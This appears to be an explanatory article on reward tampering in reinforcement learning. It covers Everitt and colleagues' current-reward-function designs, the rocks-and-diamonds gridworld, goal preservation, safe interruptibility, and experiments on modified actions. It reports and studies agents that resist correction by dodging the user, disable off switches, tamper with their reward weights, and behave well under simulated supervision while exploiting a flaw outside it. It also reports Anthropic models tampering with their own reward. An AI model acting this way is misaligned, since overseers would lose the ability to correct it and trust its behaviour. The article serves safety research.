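# Scoring an AI agent's plans by its principal's current preferences to remove the incentive to tamper

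## Why an agent may tamper with its own reward

Reward tampering is when an AI agent raises its score by altering whatever produces the score, rather than by doing the task its designers intended. The problem arises in reinforcement learning, where an agent tries actions, receives a number called the reward, and gradually learns the behaviour that collects the most of it. A program computes the reward. This program may take data from a camera or have learned from the ratings of human judges. The program, the camera and the judges are all part of the world the agent acts on, so an agent with enough access can interfere with them. If that brings in more reward than the task does, an agent that is good at maximising reward will do it.

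One family of remedies leaves the agent able to tamper but changes how it scores its plans. The agent scores each plan by the preferences that its principal (the person or group whose wishes it should serve) holds when the agent decides, or by some other standard that the agent cannot change. A plan then earns nothing extra for changing the standard later. The drawback is that an agent tied to present preferences may keep serving them, or even defend them, after the principal has reconsidered and rejected them.

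### Two reward functions where the textbook has one

The usual mathematical model is the Markov decision process. At each step t, the world is in a state Sₜ and the agent takes an action Aₜ. The probabilities of the next state depend only on Sₜ and Aₜ, and each state has a reward Rₜ. The agent tries to find the rule for choosing actions that gives the highest expected sum of rewards over an episode, meaning all the steps until the run ends. A chess program might get a reward for winning, and a factory robot for assembling parts correctly.

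The model assumes that a designer can attach a reward to every state so that an agent earns the most total reward by doing the task. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, drop that assumption and distinguish two reward functions. The intended reward function is the rule that would capture what the principal wants. The implemented reward function is the mechanism that actually scores the agent at a given time, typically a program on a nearby computer. The agent receives R(Sₜ; Θₜ), where Θₜ (theta) stands for the settings of the implemented function at step t, while the principal cares about R(Sₜ; Θ*), where Θ* stands for the intended settings. Θₜ has a time index because the settings can change from one step to the next, including through the agent's own actions.

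Not every such change is tampering. A principal who corrects a faulty reward function also changes Θₜ, and an agent that asks the principal for the correction influences its reward in a way the principal wants. Everitt and colleagues distinguish tampering from legitimate influence with a set of conditions. The principal assumes, explicitly or implicitly, that the agent will not modify the source code or interfere with the feedback that trains the function. As long as these conditions hold, the implemented function should eventually match the intended one. Reward function tampering is influence that makes one of them fail.

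### The function and its input

*Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), an experiment by the AI company Anthropic on its own language models, compares reward tampering to an employee hacking the payroll system to add a zero to their monthly salary. Many reward functions learn from human feedback, and tampering with these can take a milder form. Everitt and colleagues imagine an agent that receives wireless updates from its manufacturer and works out how to write its own update, which gives it the maximum reward whatever happens.

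Input tampering leaves the reward function intact but corrupts the information that reaches it. In the standard example, a self-driving car finds a bug in its GPS receiver that makes it appear to be at its destination. The program that rewards arrival still works correctly, but the car gets the reward and stops driving before it arrives. In the extreme case, an agent uses a "delusion box" to control all the input to its reward function.

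Tampering with the reward function and tampering with its input differ in ways that matter for a remedy. An implemented reward function takes a string of bits, so a designer or an agent can feed it any input and read the output. The link between the world and the sensor takes the state of the world as its input, and nobody can query that at will. Input tampering also has a natural deterrent when the agent sees through the same camera as its reward function. Fooling the function then blinds the agent too, and it may need the view. This deterrent disappears if the agent and the reward function have separate cameras.

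As a real example of reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues cite rats that had an electrode in the brain's pleasure centre and pressed the button that triggered it until they forgot to eat and sleep. They judged in 2021 that reinforcement learners mostly lacked the capability for serious tampering. That judgement now looks dated because Anthropic's models have since tampered with their own reward in 45 of 32,768 trials. The setting was artificial, but the models had not been trained on that particular act.

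### Rocks and diamonds

Everitt and colleagues carry one small example through their whole analysis. It is a gridworld, a board of tiles on which the agent moves one tile at a time, and the agent can push an object by walking into it. There are a diamond, two rocks and a goal area. The principal wants the diamond in the goal area and the rocks out of it. The implemented reward at each step is

reward = (diamond weight × diamonds in the goal area) + (rock weight × rocks in the goal area).

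The weights start out wrong, at −1 for diamonds and +1 for rocks. Each weight has its own tile on the board, and stepping on the tile flips that weight between −1 and +1. Another tile represents the user, and visiting it sets both weights to their intended values, +1 for diamonds and −1 for rocks. The reward function becomes correct if the agent visits the user and does not step on the weight tiles.

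With one diamond and two rocks, the possible settings give the following rewards once the best load is in place. The last column shows the score under the intended rule, diamonds minus rocks.

| Diamond weight, rock weight | How the agent gets there | Best load | Reward received per step | Intended reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1, +1 | avoids the user and the tiles | two rocks | 2 | −2 |
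| +1, −1 | visits the user | the diamond | 1 | +1 |
| +1, +1 | avoids the user, flips the diamond weight | all three | 3 | −1 |
| −1, −1 | avoids the user, flips the rock weight | nothing | 0 | 0 |

A standard agent, which maximises the reward it will actually receive, therefore chooses the third row: it sets both weights to +1 and collects everything. Honest behaviour earns a third as much reward. The first row is also tampering, even though the agent changes no weight, because it earns its two points a step by avoiding the correction. This is the worst of the four outcomes by the principal's measure.

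Whether an agent gains from tampering depends on the length of the episode. Suppose, purely for illustration, that the agent can visit the user and deliver the diamond by step 10, avoid the user and deliver two rocks by step 20, or flip the diamond weight and deliver all three objects by step 40. Ignoring rewards for partial deliveries, the totals over 100 steps are 90, 160 and 180. The honest first plan earns the most in episodes shorter than 30 steps, the second between 30 and 80, and the third beyond 80. Flipping the weight delays the reward once but increases it at every later step, so an agent with a short horizon can look well behaved simply because it lacks the time to benefit from tampering.

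An agent may have an incentive to tamper with its reward weights even when they start out right. This is the case on the rocks-and-diamonds board in *ai_safety_gridworlds*, DeepMind's published code for experiments of this kind, which has no user. The board's larger level holds one diamond and three rocks. Leaving the weights alone yields 1 point a step. One step onto the rock switch raises the best possible reward to 4 points a step, while the hidden score that tracks the principal's wishes falls from +1 to −2.

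Agents do learn to tamper in practice. In *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, Everitt, Kumar and Hutter trained a standard agent on a rocks-and-diamonds gridworld, and it quickly discovered that tampering increased its reward. It got more reward than the non-tampering agent they compared it with but did much worse at the diamond task, so a developer who watched only the reward would have kept the wrong agent. The experiment is a toy in which the means of tampering lie a few tiles from the start. Although it is good evidence about what the objective favours, it is weak evidence about how often a real-world system would find a similar way to tamper.

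### How to read a causal influence diagram

A table works for four settings of two weights, but for anything larger, Everitt and colleagues use causal influence diagrams, which are graphs whose nodes are the variables of a decision problem. Squares stand for the agent's decisions, diamonds for the rewards it maximises, and circles for everything else. A solid arrow means one variable can causally affect another. A dotted arrow runs into a decision from a variable whose value the agent knows when it decides.

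An agent has an instrumental goal to bring something about if it is able to do so and if doing so raises its reward. In the diagram, influence travels only along the arrows. A variable can therefore be an instrumental goal only if it lies on a directed path that starts at one of the agent's decisions and ends at a reward. For the gridworld, two paths from the first action to the next reward matter:

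- A₁ → S₂ → R₂. The agent moves an object, and the new position brings in reward. This is the path the principal wants it to use.
- A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂. The agent changes the weights, and the changed weights bring in reward. This is the tampering path.

The test can only rule out an instrumental goal. If no path runs through a variable, the agent has no instrumental goal to influence it, whatever the numerical values are. If a path does exist, the agent may or may not have such a goal, because an arrow means only that one thing *can* affect another. If the implemented reward function already gave the maximum reward in every state, for example, the arrows would be the same but the agent would gain nothing by tampering. Everitt and colleagues therefore claim only that a standard agent "may" have an instrumental goal to tamper, and the gridworld arithmetic was needed to show that it does.

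A second reading rule covers variables that affect reward only through the agent's own later decisions. The agent's only reason to influence such a variable is to make it more informative. For example, a driver wipes the windscreen to see better, and this helps the car reach its destination only through how the driver then steers.

The word "reward" needs care in any result derived this way. In *Modeling AGI Safety Frameworks with Causal Influence Diagrams*, Everitt, Kumar and colleagues (2019) call the agent's utility "a kind of fiction". After training, a system may run with frozen parameters and receive no reward, but it still acts as if it were maximising the reward it had in training. They consider the diagram a fair tool as long as that description predicts the system's behaviour. The description fits less well where the system's limits or breakages drive what it does.

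The other caution is that whoever draws the diagram chooses its nodes. The textbook diagram of a Markov decision process has one node for the state of the world and no separate node for the reward settings, so it doesn't show the path by which the agent could tamper. Splitting the state node into two, one for the reward settings and one for everything else, makes that path visible. A proof that an incentive is absent also depends on the claim that the arrows missing from the diagram are missing from the world, and most disputes about particular designs are about whether a given arrow belongs in the diagram.

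### Tampering and gaming

An agent can also collect undeserved reward without interfering with the reward process. The best-known case is a boat-racing video game in which the player earns points at checkpoints along the course. The agent learned to circle the checkpoints endlessly instead of finishing the race. The code was unchanged and the sensors were accurate, but the designers had written a rule that rewarded the wrong behavior. Everitt and colleagues call this gaming and distinguish it from tampering.

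Researchers use these terms differently. Anthropic treats reward tampering as a special and more troubling form of specification gaming, its term for satisfying the letter of the training but not the spirit. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) formally defines reward hacking as the case where optimising an imperfect proxy for the true reward leads to poor performance on the true reward. The agent that sets both weights to +1 fits that definition as well as the boat does. Even Everitt and colleagues class input tampering, in which a doctored input makes the reward function give the wrong reward, as a kind of gaming.

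Exploiting a bad reward rule and tampering with the rule are still worth distinguishing because they need different fixes. A better-written rule would have fixed the boat's behavior, but it would not fix that of the agent on DeepMind's board, where the rule is already right and the agent gains reward by replacing it. An agent with no incentive to tamper will still exploit a bad rule.

Whether an agent is tampering depends on a decision by the analyst. If the analyst treats the gridworld's weight tiles as ordinary floor, the reward becomes a fixed function of the board, tiles included, which the agent maximises as it should. Everitt and colleagues accept that, in a standard Markov decision process, there is no fact of the matter about tampering until someone designates part of the environment as the reward function and states the conditions under which it should come to match the intended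 one.

### Scoring with something the next action cannot change

Everitt and colleagues do not expect isolating or encrypting the reward function to prevent tampering indefinitely, since a sufficiently capable agent may find a way around most defences. Their alternative leaves the weight tiles within the agent's reach but removes its incentive to step on them.

In terms of the diagram, the designer has to take the sensitive variable off every path from a decision to a reward, and nearly all the analysed designs do this in one of two ways. Some score the whole imagined future with the current version of the variable. The first weights Θ₁ are already set when the agent chooses its first action A₁, and no arrow runs from A₁ to Θ₁, so the agent can't change those weights even if different ones might give it a higher score. Other designs score with a quantity the agent cannot influence, such as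 what the principal really wants, or what the weights would have become had the agent followed some fixed and harmless routine. The agent then has to estimate that quantity, so these designs are harder to specify and require more computation.

Scoring plans with the current version of the reward function is simpler, but the current version can change at each step. On the board, the weights at step 1 reward rocks and count each diamond as −1. An agent that scores every plan by these weights gains nothing from turning the diamond weight to +1, because it still counts diamonds as −1. Visiting the user, however, would make the agent pursue diamonds in its next choices. Whether the agent now avoids the user depends on whether its planning takes that change into account.

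## Planning with the current reward function while foreseeing changes to it

An agent that scores its plans by the current weights and foresees what a correction would make it do later will avoid the user. Its objective differs from the standard agent's in one place.

### One changed subscript

Let m be the last step of the episode. At step k, the standard agent looks for the plan with the highest expected value of

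Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ), summed over t = k+1, …, m.

It scores each future state with the settings that will be in force when that state arrives. Under current-reward-function optimisation, the agent maximises

Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ), summed over the same steps.

Now every future state gets its score from the settings at step k, the moment of choice.

The new objective requires more of the agent than standard reinforcement learning, where an agent can learn from a stream of reward numbers without knowing how they arise. Everitt and colleagues describe an agent that uses a world model to simulate the states each plan would probably lead to, then scores those states with the current reward function. This is easiest when the agent knows its reward function, because it has to score states that may never occur.

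### From the Gödel machine to formal models

Everitt and colleagues (2021) suggest that the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber may have been the first to run into reward function tampering, while designing a program that could rewrite any part of itself. The program, described in *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003), combines an ordinary problem solver with a proof searcher. The searcher works through candidate rewrites and proofs until it can prove that making a particular rewrite now gives higher utility than leaving the code alone. Utility is typically the total reward the machine expects over the rest of its life. The machine carries out the rewrite only after finding the proof, and the rewrite may replace the proof searcher too.

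The same test applies when the rewrite would alter the utility function. The machine first has to prove that the new function is, as Schmidhuber later put it, "useful according to the present utility function". A rewrite that merely made every future score look high would fail. The machine also has to pass up real improvements that it cannot prove, because any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. With limited computing resources, it also passes up those it cannot prove in time.

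Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring studied self-modifying agents in 2011, within the mathematical theory of general reinforcement learning. In their model, as Hibbard (2012) summarises it in *Model-based Utility Functions*, the agent can change its own program, and the program it runs at the next step is the one with the highest expected value. Also in 2011, Daniel Dewey, who saw the same danger in reinforcement learners, proposed an agent that computes utility itself from a pool of candidate utility functions, adjusting their weights as it observes more.

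### Three ways to value a self-modification

*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) is the fullest early treatment. In its model, every action combines an ordinary move in the world with a choice of what the agent will use from the next step on, either a new policy (its rule for choosing actions) or a new utility function, which plays the role of the reward function here. Utility lies between 0 and 1 at each step, and a discount factor γ makes later steps count for less. The model deliberately overstates what real systems can do by letting the agent make any modification at any time, so that a proof that such an agent refrains from harmful changes also covers agents with fewer options.

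They compare three value functions, meaning three ways for an agent to work out how good a plan is.

| Agent | Scores the future with | Expects later actions to come from | Effect on self-modification | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the utility function it will have then | either its present or its future policy | promotes it | an agent that cares only about surviving |
| Ignorant | its present utility function | its present policy | indifferent | damage to itself |
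| Realistic | its present utility function | its future policy | discourages it | resistance to modification |

The running example from Everitt and colleagues is an agent that plays chess by typing moves into a text interface and receives a reward for legal moves and wins. A bug in the interface lets it type a command that replaces its utility function with one that always returns 1. They prove that a policy which always makes this replacement is optimal for the hedonistic agent, a category that includes standard reinforcement learners. Utility is at most 1 per step, so the discounted total is at most 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 if γ is 0.9, and the replacement reaches that maximum whatever happens on the chessboard. The agent then has no reason to play chess. In the worst case it cares only about staying in operation to keep collecting its maximal score, and its designers may find it hard to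 stop.

The ignorant agent evaluates future outcomes correctly but predicts them wrongly, because it assumes that its present policy will choose all its later actions, whatever it does to itself now. It therefore gives the same value to two plans that differ only in a self-modification, and may pick either. It has no incentive to change its goals, but it also has no incentive to avoid changing them by accident, as a Mars rover might if it drove into a rock and damaged its computer.

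The realistic agent judges outcomes by its present utility function and correctly forecasts which policy will be acting later. It refuses the chess bug because a later self that scores 1 for every move would win fewer games, and the agent still counts wins. Everitt and colleagues prove more generally that if the first policy is optimal by the realistic value function, then every policy the agent later switches to also acts optimally by the *first* utility function, in every situation the agent actually reaches. The proof rules out a worse successor at each step. If the agent chose a successor that would act worse, by the first utility function, after some possible observation, then keeping the old policy would have had a higher expected value, so the choice was not optimal.

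The paper acknowledges limits to the guarantee. A successor policy may behave badly in situations that the agent never gets into. The theorem also doesn't cover input tampering, so the chess agent may still make the chess program report wins that never happened. The paper calls the realistic agent's good performance "nearly tautological", since it measures performance by the first utility function, which is exactly what that agent maximises. It was harder to foresee that the other two agents, which look like small variations, can do arbitrarily badly. The model also assumes that the agent knows which actions would modify it, and the paper leaves open how an agent would learn this.

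### An agent at odds with its later self

Under current-reward-function optimisation, the objective can differ from one step to the next because Θₖ may change with k. An agent on the board might spend several steps pushing rocks into the goal area, meet the user, and then spend several more pushing the same rocks out to make room for the diamond. Each step is sensible under the weights at that step, but the full sequence is wasteful under any single set of weights. This conflict is called time-inconsistency (TI).

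A TI-considering agent plans with the knowledge that its later actions may follow a different reward function. It is the realistic agent of 2016 under a new name. Everitt and colleagues give an algorithm for it that works backwards from the end of the episode. For the last decision, the agent works out the best action for every combination of state and reward settings, scored by those settings. It then does the same for each earlier step, taking into account what it would do later in each case. When it reaches the present, it can predict how it would act under any future settings, and it scores the outcomes of those actions with its current settings. This takes more computation than ordinary planning because the agent has to predict changes to its reward function as well as changes to the world. Some learning algorithms may get the same effect without the explicit calculation, such as variants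 of SARSA, a method that updates its estimates using the action the agent actually takes next.

### Why preservation is the one goal left

To analyse this agent, Everitt and colleagues draw a diagram in which the agent at each step is a separate player with its own rewards. Write R₃¹ for the reward at step 3 as the agent at step 1 scores it. The old tampering path, A₁ → Θ₂ → R₂, is gone, because R₂¹ depends on Θ₁ and not on Θ₂. A longer path survives:

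A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃¹.

The agent may still have a reason to influence its reward function. Its first action changes the reward settings, the changed settings alter its next action, and that action changes the world in a way the agent at step 1 cares about. In principle, the settings at step 2 could be useful to the agent at step 1 in four ways. They could enter its score directly, affect the world directly, carry information that helps a later choice, or determine what the agent pursues later. Each assumption below removes one of the first three.

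- **State-based.** A reward function scores the state of the world only, and the settings in force at the time make no difference to the score.
- **Private.** The settings influence the world only through the agent's actions.
- **Uninformative.** Once the agent knows the present state and action, the settings tell it nothing more about which state comes next.

The only remaining effect is on the later self's choices. The agent at step 1 wants those choices to score well by Θ₁, and the dependable way to get them is for its later self to still maximise reward according to Θ₁. So, under the three assumptions, the only instrumental goal a TI-considering agent may have for its reward function is to preserve it.

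"Preserve" here means only that the actions that are best under the new settings must also be among the best under the old ones. Doubling both weights on the board, from −1 and +1 to −2 and +2, would change the scores but not the agent's decisions, so the agent would have no reason to prevent it.

The assumptions can fail in ordinary ways, and each failure brings back a motive for changing the reward function.

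If other agents can inspect an agent's reward function, its contents affect how they behave. The agent might then adopt a more cooperative reward function to convince them that it will cooperate, which is the failure Everitt and colleagues describe. An agent facing blackmail could similarly gain from a reward function that visibly rules out paying.

The reward function's settings become informative when the person who updates them knows something the agent does not. Suppose a delivery robot's operator penalises one bridge because it is about to close. A robot whose only goal is to deliver quickly could gain from provoking an update, since the update would warn it about the bridge. Everitt and colleagues note more generally that the user's reaction to a modification might reveal useful information, which would give a TI-considering agent a reason to modify the reward function.

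The state-based assumption fails if the reward function refers to itself. Suppose a rule on the board pays a point for every step on which the diamond weight is +1. An agent maximising its *current* reward function would then go straight to the tile and flip the weight. A well-meaning designer might create such a dependence by adding a penalty for any self-modification. Everitt and colleagues argued in 2016 that their realistic agent needs no such penalty, and that one would be awkward to write. Some modifications are useful, such as one that speeds up the agent's computation without altering its behaviour, and it is hard to state a rule that allows these and forbids the rest.

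### Ten steps on the board

All three assumptions hold on the rocks-and-diamonds board. The weights neither move objects nor predict where they will go, and the reward counts only what lies in the goal area. The agent again starts with weights of −1 for diamonds and +1 for rocks.

Suppose the agent has time to deliver only one object, which then sits in the goal area for ten scored steps. If the agent avoids the user, its reward function will still favor rocks, so it will deliver a rock, worth 10 × (+1) = +10 by the present weights. If it visits the user, its reward function will change to favor diamonds, so it will deliver the diamond, worth 10 × (−1) = −10 by the present weights. So the agent avoids the user.

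A standard agent would have no preference in this small case, because it would receive +10 either way. After the correction, it would earn one point per step for the diamond. The change of objective that removed the incentive to tamper makes being corrected 20 points worse for the agent than not being corrected. The agent would therefore rather spend all ten steps dodging the user, leaving the goal area empty and scoring 0, than accept the correction.

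With time to deliver everything, the comparison over ten scored steps looks like this:

| First move | What the later self delivers | Reward a standard agent would receive | Score by the weights at step 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the user and both tiles | two rocks | +20 | +20 |
| Visit the user | the diamond | +10 | −10 |
| Flip the diamond weight | two rocks and the diamond | +30 | +10 |
| Flip the rock weight | nothing | 0 | 0 |

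The standard agent flips the diamond weight. The TI-considering agent leaves both tiles alone, as its designers hoped, but it also avoids the user, which they did not want. It gathers rocks for the whole episode and scores −20 by the principal's own measure, while the standard agent scores −10 despite tampering.

The worse the corrected behaviour scores under an agent's current reward function, the further the agent will go to avoid the correction. In the same example, if the principal had wanted to change only the diamond weight, so that the agent would collect everything, the correction would lower the agent's score from 20 to 10 under the current weights. The agent loses 2 points for every scored step it spends on a detour, so it would go up to five steps out of its way to avoid the change and would accept it if the detour were any longer.

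### Goal preservation as a general tendency

The board is a small example of an older argument. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) describes tendencies it expects in sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design unless the designers explicitly counteract them. It argues that almost all such systems will protect their utility functions from modification because, as the table shows, a goal is more likely to be reached if the agent's future self still pursues it. *rational agents have universal drives* (2013) restates the argument with a chess robot that resists a change that would make it play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess.

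The same text describes exceptions in which a system may accept new goals because the alternative, such as shutdown, is worse by its current goals. A very poor system might accept payment to promote a marketer's products, and a defeated military system might accept a modified utility function that keeps some of its original goals rather than be destroyed.

Hibbard proved that an agent keeps its utility function if, at each step, its policy chooses the pair of action and next policy with the highest expected utility. Suppose that in some situation this agent strictly preferred to switch to a different policy. Then there must be some next observation after which the different policy would do better than the agent's own. But the agent's own policy, by definition, already chooses the best available pair after that observation, including any pair the other policy would choose. The agent therefore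 never strictly prefers to switch, so it keeps its policy and, with it, its utility function.

This result assumes that the discount factor is constant, that the environment can neither read nor write the agent's program, and that the agent changes itself only for a strict improvement. The ban on reading resembles the privacy assumption. The ban on writing excludes interference by others, so Hibbard's proof covers only what the agent would do to itself. Everitt and colleagues observed in 2016 that Hibbard's statement is also true of ignorant agents. An ignorant agent sees no difference between changing itself and staying the same, so the third condition stops it from changing. Without that condition, it might do anything to itself. Everitt and colleagues' own theorem drops the condition and lets the agent break ties in any way, and the realistic agent still makes only harmless modifications.

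These results also correct Omohundro's argument in one respect. An agent preserves its goals if it foresees how a modification would change its later choices and judges the result by its present utility function. The hedonistic and ignorant agents each lack one of these properties and do not preserve their goals, so being intelligent and having a goal is not enough.

### When preservation is what the principal wants

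Preserving the current reward function can be the right behaviour. Suppose DeepMind's board again has one diamond, three rocks and the correct weights. By those weights, leaving them alone gives +10 over ten scored steps. Flipping the rock weight would lead the agent to deliver all four objects later, which scores 10 × (1 − 3) = −20 by the present weights. The TI-considering agent therefore stays off the tile and delivers only the diamond. It would also go out of its way to avoid stepping on the tile by accident, which an agent indifferent to such changes has no reason to do. The same motive would lead it to keep out an intruder who wanted to replace its reward function.

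The agent reasons the same way here as in the case with the wrong weights. The diagram has a node for the reward settings at step 2, but it doesn't show whether a change is an accident, an attack or a correction by the principal. The agent therefore resists any change to the extent that it lowers the agent's score under the present reward function. If that function is wrong, the agent keeps serving, and may actively protect, preferences that the principal has already tried to correct. On the board, it protects them by taking a detour around one tile. A more capable agent could use any method that kept the update from arriving.

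Everitt and colleagues listed this resistance in 2016 as the first of three problems with realistic agents. The other two show that an agent may also resist learning and exploration, not only corrections by hand. If an agent learns its utility function from experience, and learning works by altering the function it is maximising, the agent can foresee that its later self will want something else, so it gains by modifying itself to stop learning. Designers also often make an agent try unpromising actions now and then, so that it does not get stuck with a wrong picture of the world. Such actions usually lower expected utility, so the agent may modify itself to stop exploring.

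According to the 2021 analysis, the choice depends on the setting, and a TI-considering agent suits one where protecting the reward function from accidents matters more than letting the user change it. This condition is hard to meet early in a system's life, when its reward function is most likely to be wrong.

London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, extend a standard framework of decision theory to agents that are unsure what they value, and prove that under broad conditions pausing to refine one's values has strictly positive expected utility. This gives some support to the view that a rational agent should welcome changes to its values, but the result does not apply to the agent on the board. A TI-considering agent treats its current reward function as settled, so a visit to the user cannot teach it anything about what it ought to want. It foresees only that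 its later self will deliver the wrong object.

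## Planning with the current reward function while ignoring changes to it

A TI-considering agent avoids the user because it predicts how it will act after the correction. A TI-ignoring agent instead chooses each action as if its present reward function would also guide all its later actions. Both agents maximise the same sum, Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ), and differ only in the later choices they assume when predicting the future states Sₜ.

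At step k, the agent simulates the outcomes of different policies, scores them with Θₖ, and takes the first action of the best policy. At step k+1, it does the same with Θₖ₊₁. Everitt and colleagues point out that this is simpler than the TI-considering algorithm, because the agent does not have to predict how its reward function will change.

Economists have described the same two kinds of planner in people. In 1955 Robert Strotz analysed people whose preferences shift predictably over time, such as someone who plans in January to start saving in March but in March would rather spend. Some, whom later economists call naive, never notice the pattern and keep making plans they will not carry out. Others, called sophisticated, foresee their later choices and pick the best plan they will actually follow. Naivety usually looks like a mistake in people, but a designer might build it into an AI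 agent on purpose, because the principal may want to change the agent's reward function in a way that looks bad by the old one.

### Why the agent leaves its reward function alone

The TI-considering agent had an incentive to protect its reward function because of the path A₁ → Θ₂ → A₂ → S₃ → R₃¹. In the TI-ignoring agent's diagram, a single agent takes both actions and Θ₁ guides both. This removes the arrow from Θ₂ to A₂, which breaks the path. The diagram represents the agent's objective, although in reality Θ₂ will guide A₂.

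Θ₂ could still affect a reward in two other ways. Assuming that the settings are private rules out one, and assuming that the reward is state-based rules out the other, as for the TI-considering agent. Under these assumptions, the agent has no instrumental goal to influence its reward function, not even to preserve it.

The TI-considering agent needed a third assumption, that the settings carry no information about future states. The TI-ignoring agent doesn't need this assumption because it plans as though it will never observe its later settings. If the delivery robot is TI-ignoring, it has no motive to provoke its operator into revealing a bridge closure, because its plans don't use settings updates it hasn't yet received.

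The result shows only that the agent has no motive to change its reward function. The agent may still change it as a side effect. For example, if the shortest way to a rock crosses a weight tile, the agent will walk over the tile and change its reward function.

### The same board, with the forecast left out

On the rocks-and-diamonds board, the agent again starts with weights of −1 for diamonds and +1 for rocks. If it has time to deliver only one object, which then sits in the goal area for ten scored steps, it expects +10 from delivering a rock whether or not it meets the user on the way. With time to deliver everything, its forecasts are just as flat:

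| First move | Score the agent expects | What its later self delivers | Score by the principal's measure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid the user and both tiles | +20 | two rocks | −20 |
| Visit the user | +20 | the diamond | +10 |
| Flip the diamond weight | +20 | two rocks and the diamond | −10 |
| Flip the rock weight | +20 | nothing | 0 |

Because the forecasts are tied, the agent takes the shorter route. The user's tile lies directly below the agent's starting tile, with a wall to the agent's right, so walking around the user takes two extra moves. The agent therefore walks through the user's tile, the user corrects the weights, and at the next step the agent replans and fetches the diamond. Everitt and colleagues conclude that an optimal TI-ignoring agent on this board neither avoids the user nor touches the weight tiles.

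The good outcome depends partly on the layout. The agent is indifferent to being corrected, so if the user stood a few tiles off its route, it would not go to them and would move the rocks into the goal area. A principal who relies on this design has to bring the correction to the agent.

### Interrupting an agent that is still learning

Everitt and colleagues took the idea from work on a related problem. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) studies how an operator can stop a learning agent repeatedly without teaching it to avoid being stopped. In the paper's example, a warehouse robot earns 0.6 for sorting boxes inside and 1 for carrying a box in from outside. It rains half the time, and if the robot is outside then, the operator has to shut it down and carry it in, so it earns nothing. A trip outside therefore earns 0.5 on average, and the robot learns to stay indoors,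 which nobody intended.

"Safely Interruptible Agents" treats an interruption as a temporary override of the agent's behaviour. The agent is safely interruptible if, despite many overrides during learning, its underlying policy still converges to the one that would be best if no interruption ever happened again. The override must sometimes fail at first, because an agent that is always interrupted in the same place never explores beyond it, but the probability that the override succeeds can rise towards 1.

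A two-room example shows how an agent that takes interruptions into account goes wrong. In the first room, the agent can stay for 0.9 points or move to the second room for 1 point. In the second room, it earns 1 point per step unless the operator interrupts it, which earns it nothing and sends it back. Each step's reward counts half as much as the previous step's. Without interruptions, moving is worth 1/(1 − 0.5) = 2 and staying is worth 0.9/(1 − 0.5) = 1.8. If interruptions succeed at least half the time, moving is worth at most 1.75, so the agent never leaves the first room, where the operator cannot interrupt it.

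Whether a learning algorithm falls into this trap can depend on one term in its update rule. Q-learning and SARSA both keep a table that estimates, for each action in each state, the total reward to come. After every move, they adjust the estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state. They compute that value differently:

- Q-learning uses the best action available in the next state, whether or not the agent takes it.
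- SARSA uses the action that the agent actually takes next, even if the operator forced it.

An interruption in the second room therefore lowers SARSA's estimate of that room but doesn't change Q-learning's. Orseau and Armstrong prove that Q-learning is safely interruptible and SARSA is not. SARSA becomes safely interruptible with a small change to its update, which should use the action the agent would have chosen instead of the forced one. The proofs assume a finite world in which the agent keeps trying every action in every state.

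*Safely Interruptible Agents* also answers the worry that a sufficiently intelligent agent would always resist shutdown. It describes an idealised agent that learns to act well in every deterministic computable environment, though no real computer could run it. It proves that this agent too can be safely interruptible, in a weaker sense that holds on average over time. *New paper safely interruptible agents* (2016), a post by the Berkeley research institute MIRI, presents the work as a new angle on corrigibility, meaning an agent's cooperation with correction.

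### Which algorithms foresee and which ignore

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) extends the analysis from interruptions to any mechanism that makes the executed action differ from the chosen one, including safety constraints and physical damage. It compares Q-learning, ordinary SARSA (called Empirical Sarsa in the paper), the repaired version (Virtual Sarsa) and evolution strategies, which treat each policy as a black box and search for the one with the highest total reward.

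Whether an algorithm ignores modifications depends on the objective it converges to. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa converge to the best policy for a world without modifications, while evolution strategies search for the best policy in the world as it is. Empirical Sarsa accounts for modifications at later steps but ignores them for the action it is choosing now. An earlier hypothesis was that the difference depended on whether an algorithm learns about the policy it is following, as SARSA does, or can learn about a better one, as Q-learning does. Virtual Sarsa is a counterexample, because it learns about its current policy and still ignores modifications.

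Their main experiment involves a supervisor. The agent first chooses between a simulated task and a real one, and 10% of the time it ends up in the other. Completing the simulated task honestly pays 0 and exploiting a flaw in its reward function pays 1. The real task pays 2 and 3. When the agent enters the real task, the supervisor runs its policy in simulation, and if the policy exploits the flaw there, the supervisor aborts the run at a cost of 3 to the agent. Each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 training runs. The last column follows from the pay-offs:

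| Algorithm | First choice | In simulation | In the real task | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa | real | exploits | tries to exploit | −2.6 |
| Empirical Sarsa | simulated | exploits | tries to exploit | 0.6 |
| Evolution strategies | real | completes honestly | exploits | 2.7 |

A completely honest policy would earn a reward of 1.8. Evolution strategies earned more by behaving well in the simulation and exploiting the flaw outside it. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa earned the least because the supervisor kept catching them. Langlois and Everitt consider these two arguably the most preferable, since getting caught makes the flaw in the reward function obvious to the person who could fix it.

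Two more gridworlds show a drawback of this approach. In one, a supervisor may stop the agent on its way to the goal unless the agent first disables its off switch. In the other, a bottle of whisky on the agent's path gives a small reward but makes its later moves erratic, so that it struggles to reach the goal. Agents trained with Q-learning or Virtual Sarsa leave the off switch alone but drink the whisky, while those trained with Empirical Sarsa or evolution strategies avoid the whisky but disable the switch. To get an agent that leaves the switch alone and avoids the whisky, a designer must decide beforehand which interventions the algorithm should treat as part of the world and which as overrides of the agent.

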